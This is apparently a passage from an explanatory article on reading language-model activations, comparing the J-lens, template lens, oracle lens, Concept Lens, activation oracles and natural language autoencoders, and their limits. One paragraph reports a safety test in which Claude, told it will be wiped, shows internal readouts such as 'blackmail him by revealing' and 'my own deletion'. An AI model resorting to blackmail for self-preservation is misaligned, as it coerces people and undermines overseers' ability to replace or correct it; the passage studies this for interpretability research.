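| Version | Before the carry: own / base decoder | Before the result: own / base decoder |
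|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1,136 / 1.5 | 1 / 1 |
| DPO | 33,643 / 2 | 1.5 / 1 |
| Final | 49,591 / 2 | 2 / 1 |

Both ways of decoding worked well before the result. But combining the base model's map with the later version's decoder failed almost completely before the carry, even though the base model's decoder could still read the digit from the activations there. A lens borrowed this way could therefore give a meaningless list at one token and a perfect one a few tokens later.

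The researchers did not fit new lenses to the later versions, so the experiment doesn't show whether doing so would solve the problem. Predicting the next token is also not the lens's main purpose. Using the base model's decoder gives the words that the activation would dispose the base model, rather than the fine-tuned model, to say. If fine-tuning has changed how the later layers respond to a direction, a lens made entirely from the base model will not show it.

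A lens borrowed from another model can still be useful for some purposes. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* used the base model's J++ lens to read changes in the weights of fine-tuned models, and in 11 of 12 settings a word for the hidden behaviour was among the top ten. solarkyle's collection would allow a direct test of transfer, because it includes separate lenses for Gemma 4 12B and for a version modified to stop refusing requests, each fitted on 75 prompts. A researcher could apply both lenses to the modified model's activations and compare the resulting word lists.

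### Comparing two halves of the corpus

Anyone fitting a lens can check for sampling noise with almost no extra computation. They can randomly split the corpus's documents into two halves, fit a lens on each, and apply both lenses to the same activations, taken from prompts of the kind to be studied. They can then count how many of the top ten words the two lenses share at each layer. Each document should stay in one half, because splitting it would make the lenses look more alike than they should. Averaging the two lenses' matrices gives the full lens, so there is no need to fit it separately, and *jacobian-lens* has a function for this. The Inkling release includes both half-lenses, so its users can run the check without fitting anything.

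The difference between the halves also gives an estimate of the full lens's error. If $J_A$ and $J_B$ are the two matrices and $E_A$ and $E_B$ are their errors, then

$$J_A - J_B = E_A - E_B, \qquad \frac{J_A + J_B}{2} = J + \frac{E_A + E_B}{2}$$

where $J$ is the matrix that an unlimited corpus of the same kind would give. If the errors are independent, the typical error of the full lens is half the typical difference between the halves. A word that appears in only one of the two lists should not support any conclusion. A word in both is unlikely to be a sampling accident, though it can still be wrong for a reason that affects both halves equally, as with the early positions in GPT-2.

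A second split, by kind of text, would provide the missing evidence on whether the corpus matters. This means fitting one lens on chats and another on the same number of web pages, then comparing their top ten words for the same activations. If the two lenses share seven words, and lenses fitted on two random halves of the web pages also share seven, the kind of text makes little difference for those activations. If the lenses from the random halves share nine instead, some of the words depend on the corpus, and a report of the readout should name it.

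## How much of what a model represents does the readout cover?

Even a lens fitted on unlimited text would show only part of what a model represents. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues got coherent readouts only between about 38 and 92 per cent of the model's depth. Within that band, about 25 J-lens vectors are active at a time, and they explain at most a tenth of the variance in the activations. Some of the rest is information that the model uses in a form the lens can't read.

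### The layers with a readout

To find where the band begins and ends, Gurnee and colleagues computed several statistics at each layer. One was excess kurtosis, which measures how far a few tokens' scores stand out from the rest. It is zero for a bell curve, roughly the distribution random scores would have. It stayed near zero through the first third of the layers and then rose. They also measured how often the top word at one position was still the top word a few positions later, compared with shuffled positions. This persistence rose at about the same depth and fell near the final layer, where the top words became predictions of the next token.

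Both statistics come from the lens, so they can't show whether the early layers lack content or the lens fails to read it. Some evidence suggests the lens may be failing. In the early layers, the J-lens vectors occupy a small part of activation space, which should make it hard to tell one word from another. The R-lens also finds some concepts in these layers that the J-lens misses.

An experiment with ambiguous inputs suggests that something does change in the model at about 38 per cent of its depth. Gurnee and colleagues took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" and ended them with a blend of two countries, made by mixing the starting vectors of their tokens in proportions $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$. If $h_\alpha$ is the activation that the blend produces at some layer, its position between the two pure cases is

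$$s = \frac{(h_\alpha - h_0)^\top (h_1 - h_0)}{\|h_1 - h_0\|^2}$$

which is 0 for one country and 1 for the other. In the early layers $s$ rose smoothly with $\alpha$. From about layer 38 it stayed close to 0 or 1 and switched sharply between them, as if the model had settled on one country.

Because $s$ doesn't depend on the lens, this is good evidence that the depth matters in the model itself. But it doesn't show that earlier layers contain nothing the model could output. When the input was a single country, the country's name began to appear in the J-lens after only a few layers.

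Other models may not have such clear boundaries. Gurnee and colleagues compared the arrangement of J-lens vectors between layers and found that Sonnet 4.5's layers divided into three blocks. They note that the change between blocks is more gradual in some models, and that sampling only 25 layers makes it look sharper than it is. In *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*, the consciousness researcher Erik Hoel (2026) cites an early analysis of open models in which the three blocks don't appear.

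### Twenty-five vectors, but fewer ideas

Gurnee and colleagues counted the active vectors by decomposing activations into more and more J-lens vectors, stopping when the next one explained less additional variance than a random direction would. The comparison is needed because adding even a random direction explains a little more of an activation. In a hypothetical example, the tenth J-lens vector explains another 0.5 per cent of the variance and the tenth random direction explains 0.1 per cent, so the tenth vector counts. If the 26th J-lens vector explains only 0.09 per cent and a random direction still explains 0.1 per cent, the count is 25.

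The median number of vectors was close to zero in the first third of the layers and levelled off at about 25 in the middle layers. With about 25 vectors, the decomposition explained up to 10 per cent more of the variance than the same number of random directions. *J-Space* warns against reading this as a tenth of the model's dimensions or information, since variance measures neither.

At least some of the remaining 90 per cent or more carries information. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns a large dictionary of directions from a model's activations, whether or not they correspond to words. Gurnee and colleagues found that only a small fraction of the directions learned this way aligned with the J-space. Most of the others concerned syntax and low-level bookkeeping.

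The number 25 also overstates how many separate ideas the lens detects in the model at once, because several vectors can describe one idea. To count separate ideas, the researchers had the model read 80-word lists. At each comma, they counted a list word as present if it ranked among the lens's top 25 tokens at any layer in the band. When the words were unrelated, about six of the words read so far were present, and this count did not grow as the list went on. At any single layer, only one or two were present.

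When the list came from a single category, by contrast, the readout contained words the model had not read yet. After just "shark", it contained "whale", "fish" and "submarine", and within a few items it contained nearly all 80 words of the category. The model therefore seems to represent the category through its members, which isn't the same as remembering the list. When a list changed from animals to colours, a single colour word removed most of the animals from the readout.

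The figure of six depends on the cut-off of 25 and on counting a word if it meets that cut-off at any layer in the band. It isn't a limit on the model's memory, because attention can still retrieve a word from its original position after the word has dropped out of the readout at the latest comma.

### Information that the model uses without the J-space

In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a Spanish passage that never mentioned its language. Claude had to continue the passage, say whether it changed language partway through, name the language, or answer a question that depended on the language, such as naming a famous author who wrote in it. During the question, they swapped the J-lens coordinates for "Spanish" and "French".

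Claude now said that the passage was in French. It named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, and gave the old currency as the franc instead of the peseta. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed when the researchers inserted a French sentence. They repeated the experiment with eight passages. Claude's reports and answers changed to match the swap almost every time, while its continuations and its detection of foreign sentences hardly changed.

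"Spanish" appeared in the readout about equally often in all four tasks, although only two of them depended on it. A word can therefore appear in the readout without contributing to the task. The experiment is less informative about where the model keeps the information it uses to continue in Spanish, because the swap covered only the question's tokens and Claude could presumably still take the language from the passage.

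A second experiment used information that is usually missing from the readout. To continue a text with lines of a fixed width, a model has to track the length of each line. Claude did this well, but the readout showed no numbers anywhere in the text. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, Claude answered "46" and number words appeared in the readout at twenty positions. When they asked only for the number's first letter, Claude wrote "F", but number words appeared at even more positions.

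They then swapped every number in the forties for the corresponding one in the sixties, at all positions. The answers changed to "65" and "S", but the line breaks didn't move. The results were similar across eleven passages. The unchanged line breaks add little to the argument, because a swap can't do much to numbers that were hardly present. The stronger evidence is that Claude broke the lines correctly while the readout contained no count. The same information became readable once a question required Claude to report it or work with it.

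### Removing the whole J-space

Experiments on single facts can't show how much a model depends on the J-space overall, so Gurnee and colleagues ablated the J-space as a whole, using the method described earlier, and tested Sonnet 4.5 on fourteen tasks. They strengthened the ablation by applying it to more layers. Most of the model's predictions on ordinary text changed much less than its answers to multi-step questions did.

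| Effect of the ablation | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Little or none, even when heavy | Multiple-choice questions, odd one out, finding an answer in a given text, judging sentiment, judging whether a sentence is acceptable |
| Score well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5 | Multi-step facts, trivia, analogies, decoding a Caesar cipher, translation, summaries, sonnets |
| Depends on the format | School mathematics, which suffered much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly |

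The researchers interpret this as a division between automatic processing and flexible reasoning. The mathematics finding fits well, since a model that writes down intermediate results doesn't have to hold as much internally. But trivia was among the tasks where performance fell, even though trivia questions often need only one step of recall.

The table also fits a simpler division, in which the tasks that survived only require the model to pick an option or copy something from the prompt, while the damaged ones require it to produce its own words. Removing directions that promote words could make producing them harder even if the model's reasoning were intact. The multi-step facts are hard to explain this way, because their answers are short and the ablation spares the most likely output tokens. They are therefore better evidence than the sonnets that the J-space matters for reasoning.

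The ablation also changed how Claude described experiences. When asked to narrate its stream of consciousness, Claude normally used the language of feeling and sensation. With the J-space removed from the first third of the band, it still wrote fluently but in a detached, mechanical style, while random changes of the same size had little effect. Its descriptions of another person waiting for bad news changed in the same way, so the effect is not limited to statements about itself. Before the ablation, "thinking" was among the top ten tokens in 58 per cent of the readouts, and removing directions like the one for "thinking" may simply take away Claude's words for experience.

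The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache proposed a test that depends less on vocabulary. In people, learning to connect two events separated by a gap seems to require awareness of them, but learning to connect overlapping events doesn't. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic adapted the test by giving Claude sequences in which the first word determines the last, so that "river" always comes last if "violin" comes first, for example. In preliminary results, removing the J-space impaired Claude's predictions when other words separated the two, but not when they were adjacent.

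### Is it a global workspace?

Gurnee and colleagues interpret the J-space as a global workspace, a term from the psychologist Bernard Baars's theory of human conscious access. In this theory, the brain consists largely of specialised processors that work in parallel and without awareness. A person becomes conscious of information when it enters a shared workspace of limited capacity, which broadcasts it to many processors. The person can then report it, reason with it and use it for new purposes.

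Most of the parallels come from results already described. Claude can report what is in the J-space, reason with it and apply one concept to different questions, while routine processing largely doesn't use it. Claude also has some control over what the J-space contains. When the researchers told it to think about a concept while copying unrelated text, the concept often appeared in the readout. When they told it to ignore the concept, the concept appeared less often but still more than with no instruction, much as people have trouble when they try not to think of something.

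The researchers looked for broadcasting in the model's weights. In the middle layers, the part of the next layer that works on each position separately amplified J-lens vectors about ten times as strongly as random directions. They also identified the 1 per cent of attention heads in the band that were best at copying J-lens vectors from one position to another. Disabling these heads cut the rate at which Claude reported a planted thought from 54 to 9 per cent, but changed the model's top prediction at only 5 per cent of positions in ordinary text. Disabling random heads changed the top prediction at 2 per cent of positions and did not reduce the reports.

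Gurnee and colleagues concede that the J-space differs from the brain's workspace in several ways. They found no clearly separate processors competing for entry. The brain sustains its workspace through recurrent loops, but information in a transformer passes through the layers only once for each token. Global workspace theory also predicts "ignition", a sudden, all-or-nothing entry into the workspace. The results of the experiment with blended countries resemble this, but Gurnee and colleagues consider it unclear whether the competition is as sharp as in the brain. Attention gives a model access to everything earlier in the text, whereas human working memory fades within seconds. The J-space is made of words, while people can also be conscious of images and movements.

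Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the neuroscientific version of the theory, call the finding a landmark in consciousness research. They were initially concerned that 25 concepts is far more than the three or four items human working memory usually holds, but they regard the list experiments as a partial answer. In another commentary that Anthropic invited, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long are uncertain about parts of the case for a workspace and stress that having a workspace is different from having subjective experience.

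Hoel is far more critical, arguing that the lens measures reportability because it finds whatever disposes the model to say words. On this view, it is unsurprising that reportable information is also available for reasoning and to later layers. Hoel also objects that the researchers exclude the last layers, where the readout matches the output, without a principled reason. They admit that this boundary was "somewhat post-hoc".

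The objection is strong against some of the evidence. Researchers choose J-lens vectors for their large average effect on the output, so later layers would be expected to amplify them. The objection is weaker against the language experiment, because the definition of the lens does not guarantee that swapping "Spanish" for "French" will change which author Claude names while leaving its continuation in Spanish.

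Neel Nanda also reviewed the work at Anthropic's request and posted the review on LessWrong. Nanda separates the claim that models have a "cognitive space" for intermediate results from the claim that this space resembles a global workspace. Nanda finds the evidence for the first claim overwhelming but has no strong opinion on the second and considers it the least interesting part. Nanda is not convinced of every detail about the structure of the J-space, since some of the evidence may have other explanations or may not carry over to other models. The J-lens only approximates the cognitive space, so Nanda expects it to miss some concepts and to show others that aren't there.

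Ostrow and colleagues take no position on whether there is a workspace. Their coherence theory accounts for the concepts that Claude holds in mind while copying a sentence, and allows for a J-space that explains little variance, without assuming a workspace. But the theory isn't evidence against a workspace, because a workspace would probably also consist of directions with consistent effects.

### A model with a second memory

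The Mamba models are a useful test of coverage because they keep information in two places. Besides the residual stream, each layer has a recurrent state $s_t$ that it carries from one token to the next. In simplified form,

$$s_t = A_t\, s_{t-1} + B_t\, x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t\, s_t + D_t\, x_t$$

where $x_t$ is the layer's input at token $t$ and $y_t$ is its output. $A_t$ determines how much of the old state survives, $B_t$ what the layer adds to it, and $C_t$ what it reads out.

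Wang and Reid fitted a second lens that averages the slopes from this state to the final layer. Both lenses map to the same final space, so Wang and Reid could also scale the two results to equal length and add them. The table gives the scores for Mamba-2. As in the earlier tests, each score is the scaled area under the pass@k curve, here for the top 100 tokens.

| | Residual stream | State | Both |
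|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step facts | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Multilingual | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Arithmetic | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Poetry | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Association | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Typos | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The state lens did better on all six sets of prompts, so the ordinary lens misses many concepts that are readable elsewhere in the same model. When Wang and Reid shuffled the entries of the state, the state lens's scores fell to 0.16 or less. In the other three Mamba models they tested, simply adding the two readouts together beat using the residual-stream readout alone on at least five of the six sets.

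One of their prompts shows that the residual stream readout can miss a concept that the model's state still represents. Mamba-2 read "The US state where the Space Needle is located shares its northern border with" and correctly answered "Canada". Both lenses gave "Seattle" at the end of "Needle". While the model read "its northern border", "Seattle" fell out of the residual stream's top 100 at every layer but stayed first in the state at one layer. It returned to the top of the residual readout at the last token. The reverse happened on a question about the month whose birthstone is the emerald, where "May" appeared in the residual stream but never in the state's top 100.

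It is less clear that the models reason with what the state lens shows. When Wang and Reid swapped the intermediate concept in both places at once, the Mamba models gave the new answer on only 6 or 7 of 90 questions. They then tried a different edit, which moves an activation or state $x$ towards the target even if its component along the source is negative:

$$x \leftarrow x + |x^\top a|\,(b - a)$$

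Here $a$ and $b$ are the source and target directions, each of length 1. In a task where Mamba-2 only had to name the concept, this raised successes from 114 to 333 out of 335. But on questions that required a further step, the models often said the new concept instead of using it to find the answer. Removing up to ten lens directions from Mamba-2's state changed none of its 37 initially correct answers.

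These small models answered at most 27 of the 90 questions correctly before any edit, so the failures may reflect their limited abilities more than the state. The readout results are firmer, and they also show how much a measured capacity depends on which layers researchers examine. With the state lens on only some of Mamba-1's layers, an average of 0.3 words from a long list were among the top five tokens at any one time, compared with 7.5 when the lens covered all 63 layers.

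### What an absent word shows

If a word is missing from the readout, the activation at that layer and position probably doesn't promote the word strongly across contexts. The model may still have the information and be using it. For example, the line lengths were missing from the readout while Claude was using them, and "Seattle" was missing from one part of Mamba-2 but readable in another. A concept may also be missing because it is readable only at an earlier token or has no single-token name.

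The strength of the evidence depends on how often the lens would show the concept if the model were using it. Suppose we think there is a 50 per cent chance that a model is using some concept. If the lens shows 60 per cent of the concepts in use and 5 per cent of those not in use, finding the word raises the chance to 92 per cent, and not finding it lowers the chance only to 30 per cent:

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.4}{0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.95} \approx 0.30$$

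When a model uses information automatically, the lens might show the word for it no more often than when the model isn't using it. In that case, if the chance that the model is using the information was 50 per cent before looking, it is still 50 per cent when the word doesn't appear.

A researcher can check whether the lens can show the concept by making the model report it in answer to a question about the same text. If the word still doesn't appear, its earlier absence means very little. If it does appear, as the line lengths did, the earlier absence shows that the model did not have the information in reportable form at the places examined. Finding out whether the model was using the information in some other form requires a method that doesn't depend on words, such as training a classifier to detect it and then intervening on what the classifier finds.

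## Can activations be read as phrases or sentences?

The J-lens has one direction per vocabulary token, so it can identify only concepts that fit in a single token. If Claude notices a prompt injection (text planted to take control of a model), the readout lists "prompt" and "injection" separately, and, as Gurnee and colleagues point out, the reader has to recognise that they belong together. "Photosynthesis" appears only as the fragment "phot". The readout also doesn't show how its words relate. "User", "Russian" and "English" could mean that a Russian speaker is writing in English, or that someone wants a translation.

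Adding up the vectors of a phrase's tokens doesn't solve the problem, because a sum ignores their order. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* notes that "black hole" and "hole black" would get the same vector. Computing a slope for the whole phrase is also awkward, because the chance that a model writes "hole" depends on whether it has just written "black".

### Vectors for whole words and phrases

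Gurnee and colleagues got round this by averaging activations instead of Jacobians. For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude wrote short passages that lead up to the word without containing it. The researchers averaged the model's activations at the ends of these passages. The resulting method, the template lens, gives word $w$ the direction

$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu)$$

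where $\mu_w$ is the averaged activation for the word, $\mu$ is the mean over the other words, $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. The inverse gives less weight to directions along which activations vary a lot anyway. Suppose the average for "photosynthesis" differs from the baseline by (2, 1), and the two numbers vary independently with variances of 10 and 0.5. Ignoring $\lambda$, the direction is (0.2, 2). The second number differed less from the baseline, but it counts for more because it seldom moves.

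Gurnee and colleagues compared the two lenses on 126 questions whose intermediate concepts were one to four tokens long. The J-lens did well on single-token concepts but much worse as concepts got longer, while the template lens did about equally well at every length. They found the same pattern when they swapped the vectors for two concepts. Asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, the model answered "Russian". Swapping the template vectors for "Tchaikovsky" and "Beethoven" changed the answer to "German", but swapping the J-lens vectors for the first token of each name did not.

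Like the tuned lens, the template lens relies on correlations, and in early layers it sometimes skips to the answer. A few words also appear near the top of its lists whatever the text is about.

It can find only the words on its list, and adding a word takes a few hundred runs of the model. To read unlisted phrases, the same researchers built the oracle lens, which uses two additional trained models. The first learns to turn any phrase into a template vector and is then frozen. The second, the oracle, receives an activation and proposes short phrases. Training rewards the oracle if a weighted sum of the phrases' vectors, with no negative weights, comes close to the activation. For Claude Haiku 4.5, these sums explained 31 per cent of the variance on average, after rescaling by the covariance.

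In one safety test, Claude learns from emails that a company plans to wipe it and that an executive is having an affair. The oracle lens gave "blackmail him by revealing" at a token in an email's sign-off, where the J-lens could give only "black". Most of the oracle lens's phrases resemble continuations of the text, but at full stops and line breaks they sometimes comment on the situation. One phrase at the timestamp of the email about the wipe was "This would be equivalent to my own deletion".

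The oracle is itself a language model, and its reward requires only that the vectors add up to something near the activation. A first-person sentence might get most of its reward from the word "deletion" alone, so that phrase may not be the model's private thought.

### Proposing phrases and then scoring them

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* introduces a cheaper method, Concept Lens, which separates guessing a phrase from checking it. In the first step, the model receives the original prompt and a high-ranking token from a J-lens list, such as "black", and completes the token into candidate concepts. In the second step, each candidate $C$ goes into a fixed prompt that asks the model to remember the concept and then states that the capital of France is Paris. The method takes the activations during that unrelated statement, subtracts the usual activation $\mu_t$ at each position,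 and forms a weighted average:

$$v_C = \sum_t \alpha_t\,\big(h_t(C) - \mu_t\big)$$

The score measures how closely $v_C$ and the activation $h_\ell$ agree in direction after the averaged map $J_\ell$ and final normalisation. Concept Lens therefore uses both kinds of averaging. It represents the phrase with an averaged activation and uses an averaged map to compare it with the activation from the prompt.

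To test whether $v_C$ represents the phrase, the researchers took 500 single-token words and split each into two pieces, such as "airport" into "air" and "port". On all five models, the vector built from the pieces was closest to the word's own J-lens vector in at least 98 per cent of cases. Averaging the vectors of the two pieces gave this result in at most 67 per cent of cases.

They then used 2,400 incomplete sentences, each of which can only be completed by working out an unstated concept that is several tokens long. For example, if a sentence describes the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light, the model has to identify the object as a "black hole" to answer "event horizon". The table gives the share of these concepts that ranked in the top ten at any middle layer, averaged over the five models.

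| Method | Concept in top ten |
|---|---|
| Template lens, with 38,400 listed concepts | 21.7% |
| Concept Lens with the J-lens | 36.6% |
| Concept Lens with the R-lens | 54.5% |

Much of the difference comes from the candidates, since the template lens's list contained only about a quarter of the answers. When the researchers added the right concept to the candidates, Concept Lens ranked it in the top ten in 80 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the lens.

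The first step reads the prompt, so the candidates may reflect what anyone could infer from the text. Given the prompt and the right first token, the models completed the concept correctly 89.9 per cent of the time. Only the score depends on the activation. The researchers checked it by keeping the candidates fixed and substituting an activation from a paired sentence, and the ranking shifted towards the other sentence's concept. Swapping concepts in the activation brought the answer implied by the new concept into the top ten in 28 to 61 per cent of trials, compared with at most 5 per cent for random directions. (Gurnee and colleagues set a stricter standard in their swap experiments, where the new answer had to come first.)

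A phrase can show distinctions that would be unclear from a single word. Llama-3.1-8B answered "Noor is the youngest" to two puzzles, one of which contradicted itself. Concept Lens gave "contradiction between the statements" for the contradictory puzzle and "youngest person" for the other.

### Asking a language model to describe an activation

Other methods use a language model, called a verbaliser, to describe an activation in ordinary prose. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, describe the two main early methods, Patchscopes and SelfIE, both from 2024. Both insert an activation from one prompt into the model while it processes another. For instance, a researcher could take the activation at "Jordan", put it in place of a dummy word in "The sport this person plays is", and let the model continue. These methods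 require no training, so the verbaliser has not learned to interpret inserted activations, and its output can reflect familiar word associations instead of what the activation contains.

LatentQA, also from 2024, trains the verbaliser on examples from conversations in which hidden instructions tell an assistant to behave in some way, such as talking like a pirate. The verbaliser receives activations from the conversation and a question about the assistant's tone, and learns to give the answer the instructions imply.

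Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this to a wider range of training tasks. An activation oracle receives a prompt such as "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?", in which each question mark holds the place of an activation. If $h_i$ is the oracle's own activation at a placeholder and $v_i$ is the one to be read, the oracle continues from

$$h_i' = h_i + \|h_i\|\,\frac{v_i}{\|v_i\|}$$

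This scales the inserted vector to the length of the oracle's own activation. The training data include LatentQA-style questions, yes-or-no questions, and a task of predicting up to 20 tokens before or after the activations. The prediction task needs no labels, so any text can supply examples. Training on about a million examples took 10 processor-hours for Qwen3-8B and 90 for Llama-3.3-70B. Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracles often guess wrongly and answer even when they have little evidence.

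### Natural language autoencoders

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't require a question, so researchers don't have to know what to ask and the wording of a question can't suggest the answer. The method uses two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from, and predicts the activation from those paragraphs. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce its error, and rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that let the reconstructor predict the activation accurately.

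If $\hat h$ is the reconstruction of an activation $h$ and $\bar h$ is the averaged activation over many texts, the fraction of variance explained is

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2}$$

A reconstructor that always gave the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Untrained copies write nonsense about activations, so both models are first trained on summaries of text written by another Claude model. This brings the score to 0.3 to 0.4, and the main training raises it to 0.6 to 0.8.

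The method helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, a distressed user wrote in English and mentioned vodka, and the model replied in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred that the user's first language was Russian, and they began referring to Russian before the word "vodka". When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still replied in Russian.

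They then examined five conversations, each of which had switched to a different language. In each, the descriptions mentioned the eventual language well before the reply began, and seldom mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers suspected that the switches came from training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

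The discovery in the training data is the strongest evidence here because it doesn't depend on the verbaliser. A J-lens might have shown "Russian" at the same tokens, but that word alone would not have indicated that the model was treating Russian as the user's native language, the clue that pointed to translated prompts.

### Does the verbaliser need the activation?

Li and colleagues raise the central objection to all such methods. A verbaliser is itself a language model with knowledge of the world, and activations contain a lot of information about the text that produced them. The verbaliser could infer the text from the activations and then answer from its own knowledge. Its answer would sound like a report on the target model (the model under study) but would contain nothing we couldn't get by reading the prompt. Li and colleagues call information privileged if it is available only from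 the target's internal states.

They first repeated tests from earlier work, with questions such as which currency a country uses. As a baseline, they gave the same language model the original text and the question, without any activations. The scores are averages over six kinds of question.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Verbaliser trained on LatentQA | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
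| Text only, no activations | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Neither method beat the text-only baseline on average. Li and colleagues also trained a separate model to recover the text from Llama's activations, and gave only the recovered text to an ordinary Llama model, which also averaged 0.64. A high score on these questions therefore can't show that a verbaliser reads anything beyond the prompt.

To separate the two models' knowledge, they invented people and trained the target, but not the verbaliser, on their biographies. They then asked the verbaliser about the target's activations on prompts containing only a name. When the invented facts fitted the names, so that someone with an Italian name usually came from Italy, the LatentQA verbaliser gave the right country 72 per cent of the time. When they shuffled the facts among the names, it was right 3 per cent of the time, and its answers matched the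 original facts more often than the shuffled ones the target had learned. When the names and facts were fantasy, neither method gave a correct answer.

They also tried the reverse, training the verbaliser on the fantasy people and reading activations from a target that had not been trained on them. A faithful verbaliser should have scored zero. The LatentQA verbaliser gave the fantasy answer in 12 to 45 per cent of cases, depending on the question, and Patchscopes in 24 to 50 per cent. Each question had at most ten possible answers in this version, so some of these hits were probably guesses from a memorised list, but even a guessed answer came from the verbaliser, not the target's activations.

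The zero scores on fantasy facts are harder to interpret. A model may store a person's favourite food but not retrieve it every time it reads the person's name. If the activation doesn't encode the food, even a perfect verbaliser can't report it.

### Tests on facts that the text doesn't contain

Karvonen and colleagues repeated the experiment with their own version of the shuffled facts. On open models, activation oracles gave the right answer about 14 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent for untrained verbalisers. On Claude Haiku 3.5, the oracles were right 35 per cent of the time. The researchers had trained the oracles only on the original models, so the invented facts were not in the oracles' training data. They suggest that the scores may be low partly because the target models had learned the facts weakly, since those models answered over 80 per cent of open questions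 correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions.

Another test used models that had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracles named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method based on model internals. The word was not in the prompt, so the oracles could not have found it by recovering the prompt's text. These experiments answer the strong form of the objection, that verbalisers never convey privileged information, but most of the oracles' answers were still wrong.

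Newer tests have the same problem. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls it text inversion and says it makes oracles hard to evaluate. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) trains one verbaliser to read activations from several different models, and finds trained methods do far better than Patchscopes and SelfIE. But its questions are about the text the model read, so the comparison measures how much of that text a verbaliser can recover.

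In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to guess an author's age group, native language or historical period from either the document alone, as a baseline, or an autoencoder's descriptions of Qwen's activations as it read the document. Qwen guessed better from the descriptions with almost every wording of the question. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so the clues were in the text, and Qwen apparently registered them without being able to report them. The verbaliser may instead have become better than the original Qwen at drawing such inferences. Reading the same activations with a verbaliser that started from a different model would help distinguish these explanations.

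Bazzani and Mossing also cite a less favourable result from August 2026. Researchers tried to predict whether a change to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour, and several methods that read activations, including natural language autoencoders, did no better than reading the transcript.

### Is a good reconstruction a true description?

Reconstruction can catch some wrong descriptions in a natural language autoencoder, because a description that has nothing to do with the activation should produce a poor reconstruction. But Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about it. Suppose a verbaliser writes "a king" whenever a text concerns a king's ministers. The reconstructor can learn that "a king" stands for ministers, so the reconstruction will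 be excellent even though every description is false.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a substantial share of the checkable claims were false, and that this share stayed about the same throughout training. Claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than claims about names or quotations, and true claims were more likely to recur at neighbouring tokens. These findings cover only claims about the text, which anyone can check. The error rate is unknown for claims about what the model believes or intends.

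To test whether the two models had developed a private code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information is in the meaning rather than the exact wording. This test would not reveal the mistake about kings, because a paraphrase of "a king" still refers to a king. The researchers also found that deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) argues for judging faithfulness claim by claim, because one score for a whole description can hide false statements among true ones.

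Bazzani and Mossing found more direct evidence that better reconstruction does not always make descriptions more useful. After the first 100 rounds of training, their autoencoders kept improving at reconstruction but became worse at revealing a text's historical period or the method behind a mathematical answer. They also tried adding a reward for claims that another model could verify. Accuracy improved when they used this reward briefly at the end of training, but the descriptions became vague when they used it throughout, presumably because vague statements are rarely false.

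Interventions provide a separate check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet. The line ended in "grab it", and the description of the model's activation at the line break mentioned "rabbit" as a likely rhyme. They edited the description to be about a mouse, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's activation. About half the time, the model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house".

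The edited text contained "mouse", so the edit may just have promoted that word. The second experiment avoids this problem. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt rewarded even ones, and Claude usually gave an even number. Editing the description to say that even numbers bring a penalty made odd answers more common, even though the edit didn't directly promote any odd number. But Claude's behaviour depended on small details of the set-up, and the researchers had trouble reproducing it through Anthropic's public service.

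### How these methods compare with the J-lens

Only the free-text methods can express a relation such as "the user's first language is Russian". They are also more likely to invent one, because a verbaliser can infer things that aren't in the activation. The J-lens multiplies the activation by a fixed matrix, so it cannot reason about the activation or fill gaps with plausible details. It can still give misleading words because of the averaged map or overlap between directions.

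| Method | Readout | Preparation | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| J-lens | Ranked tokens | Slopes averaged over a corpus, no training | Fragments, and words without relations |
| Template lens | Ranked words from a fixed list | A few hundred model runs per word | Skips to the answer |
| Concept Lens | Ranked tokens and phrases | An existing lens and brief calibration | Candidates inferred from the prompt |
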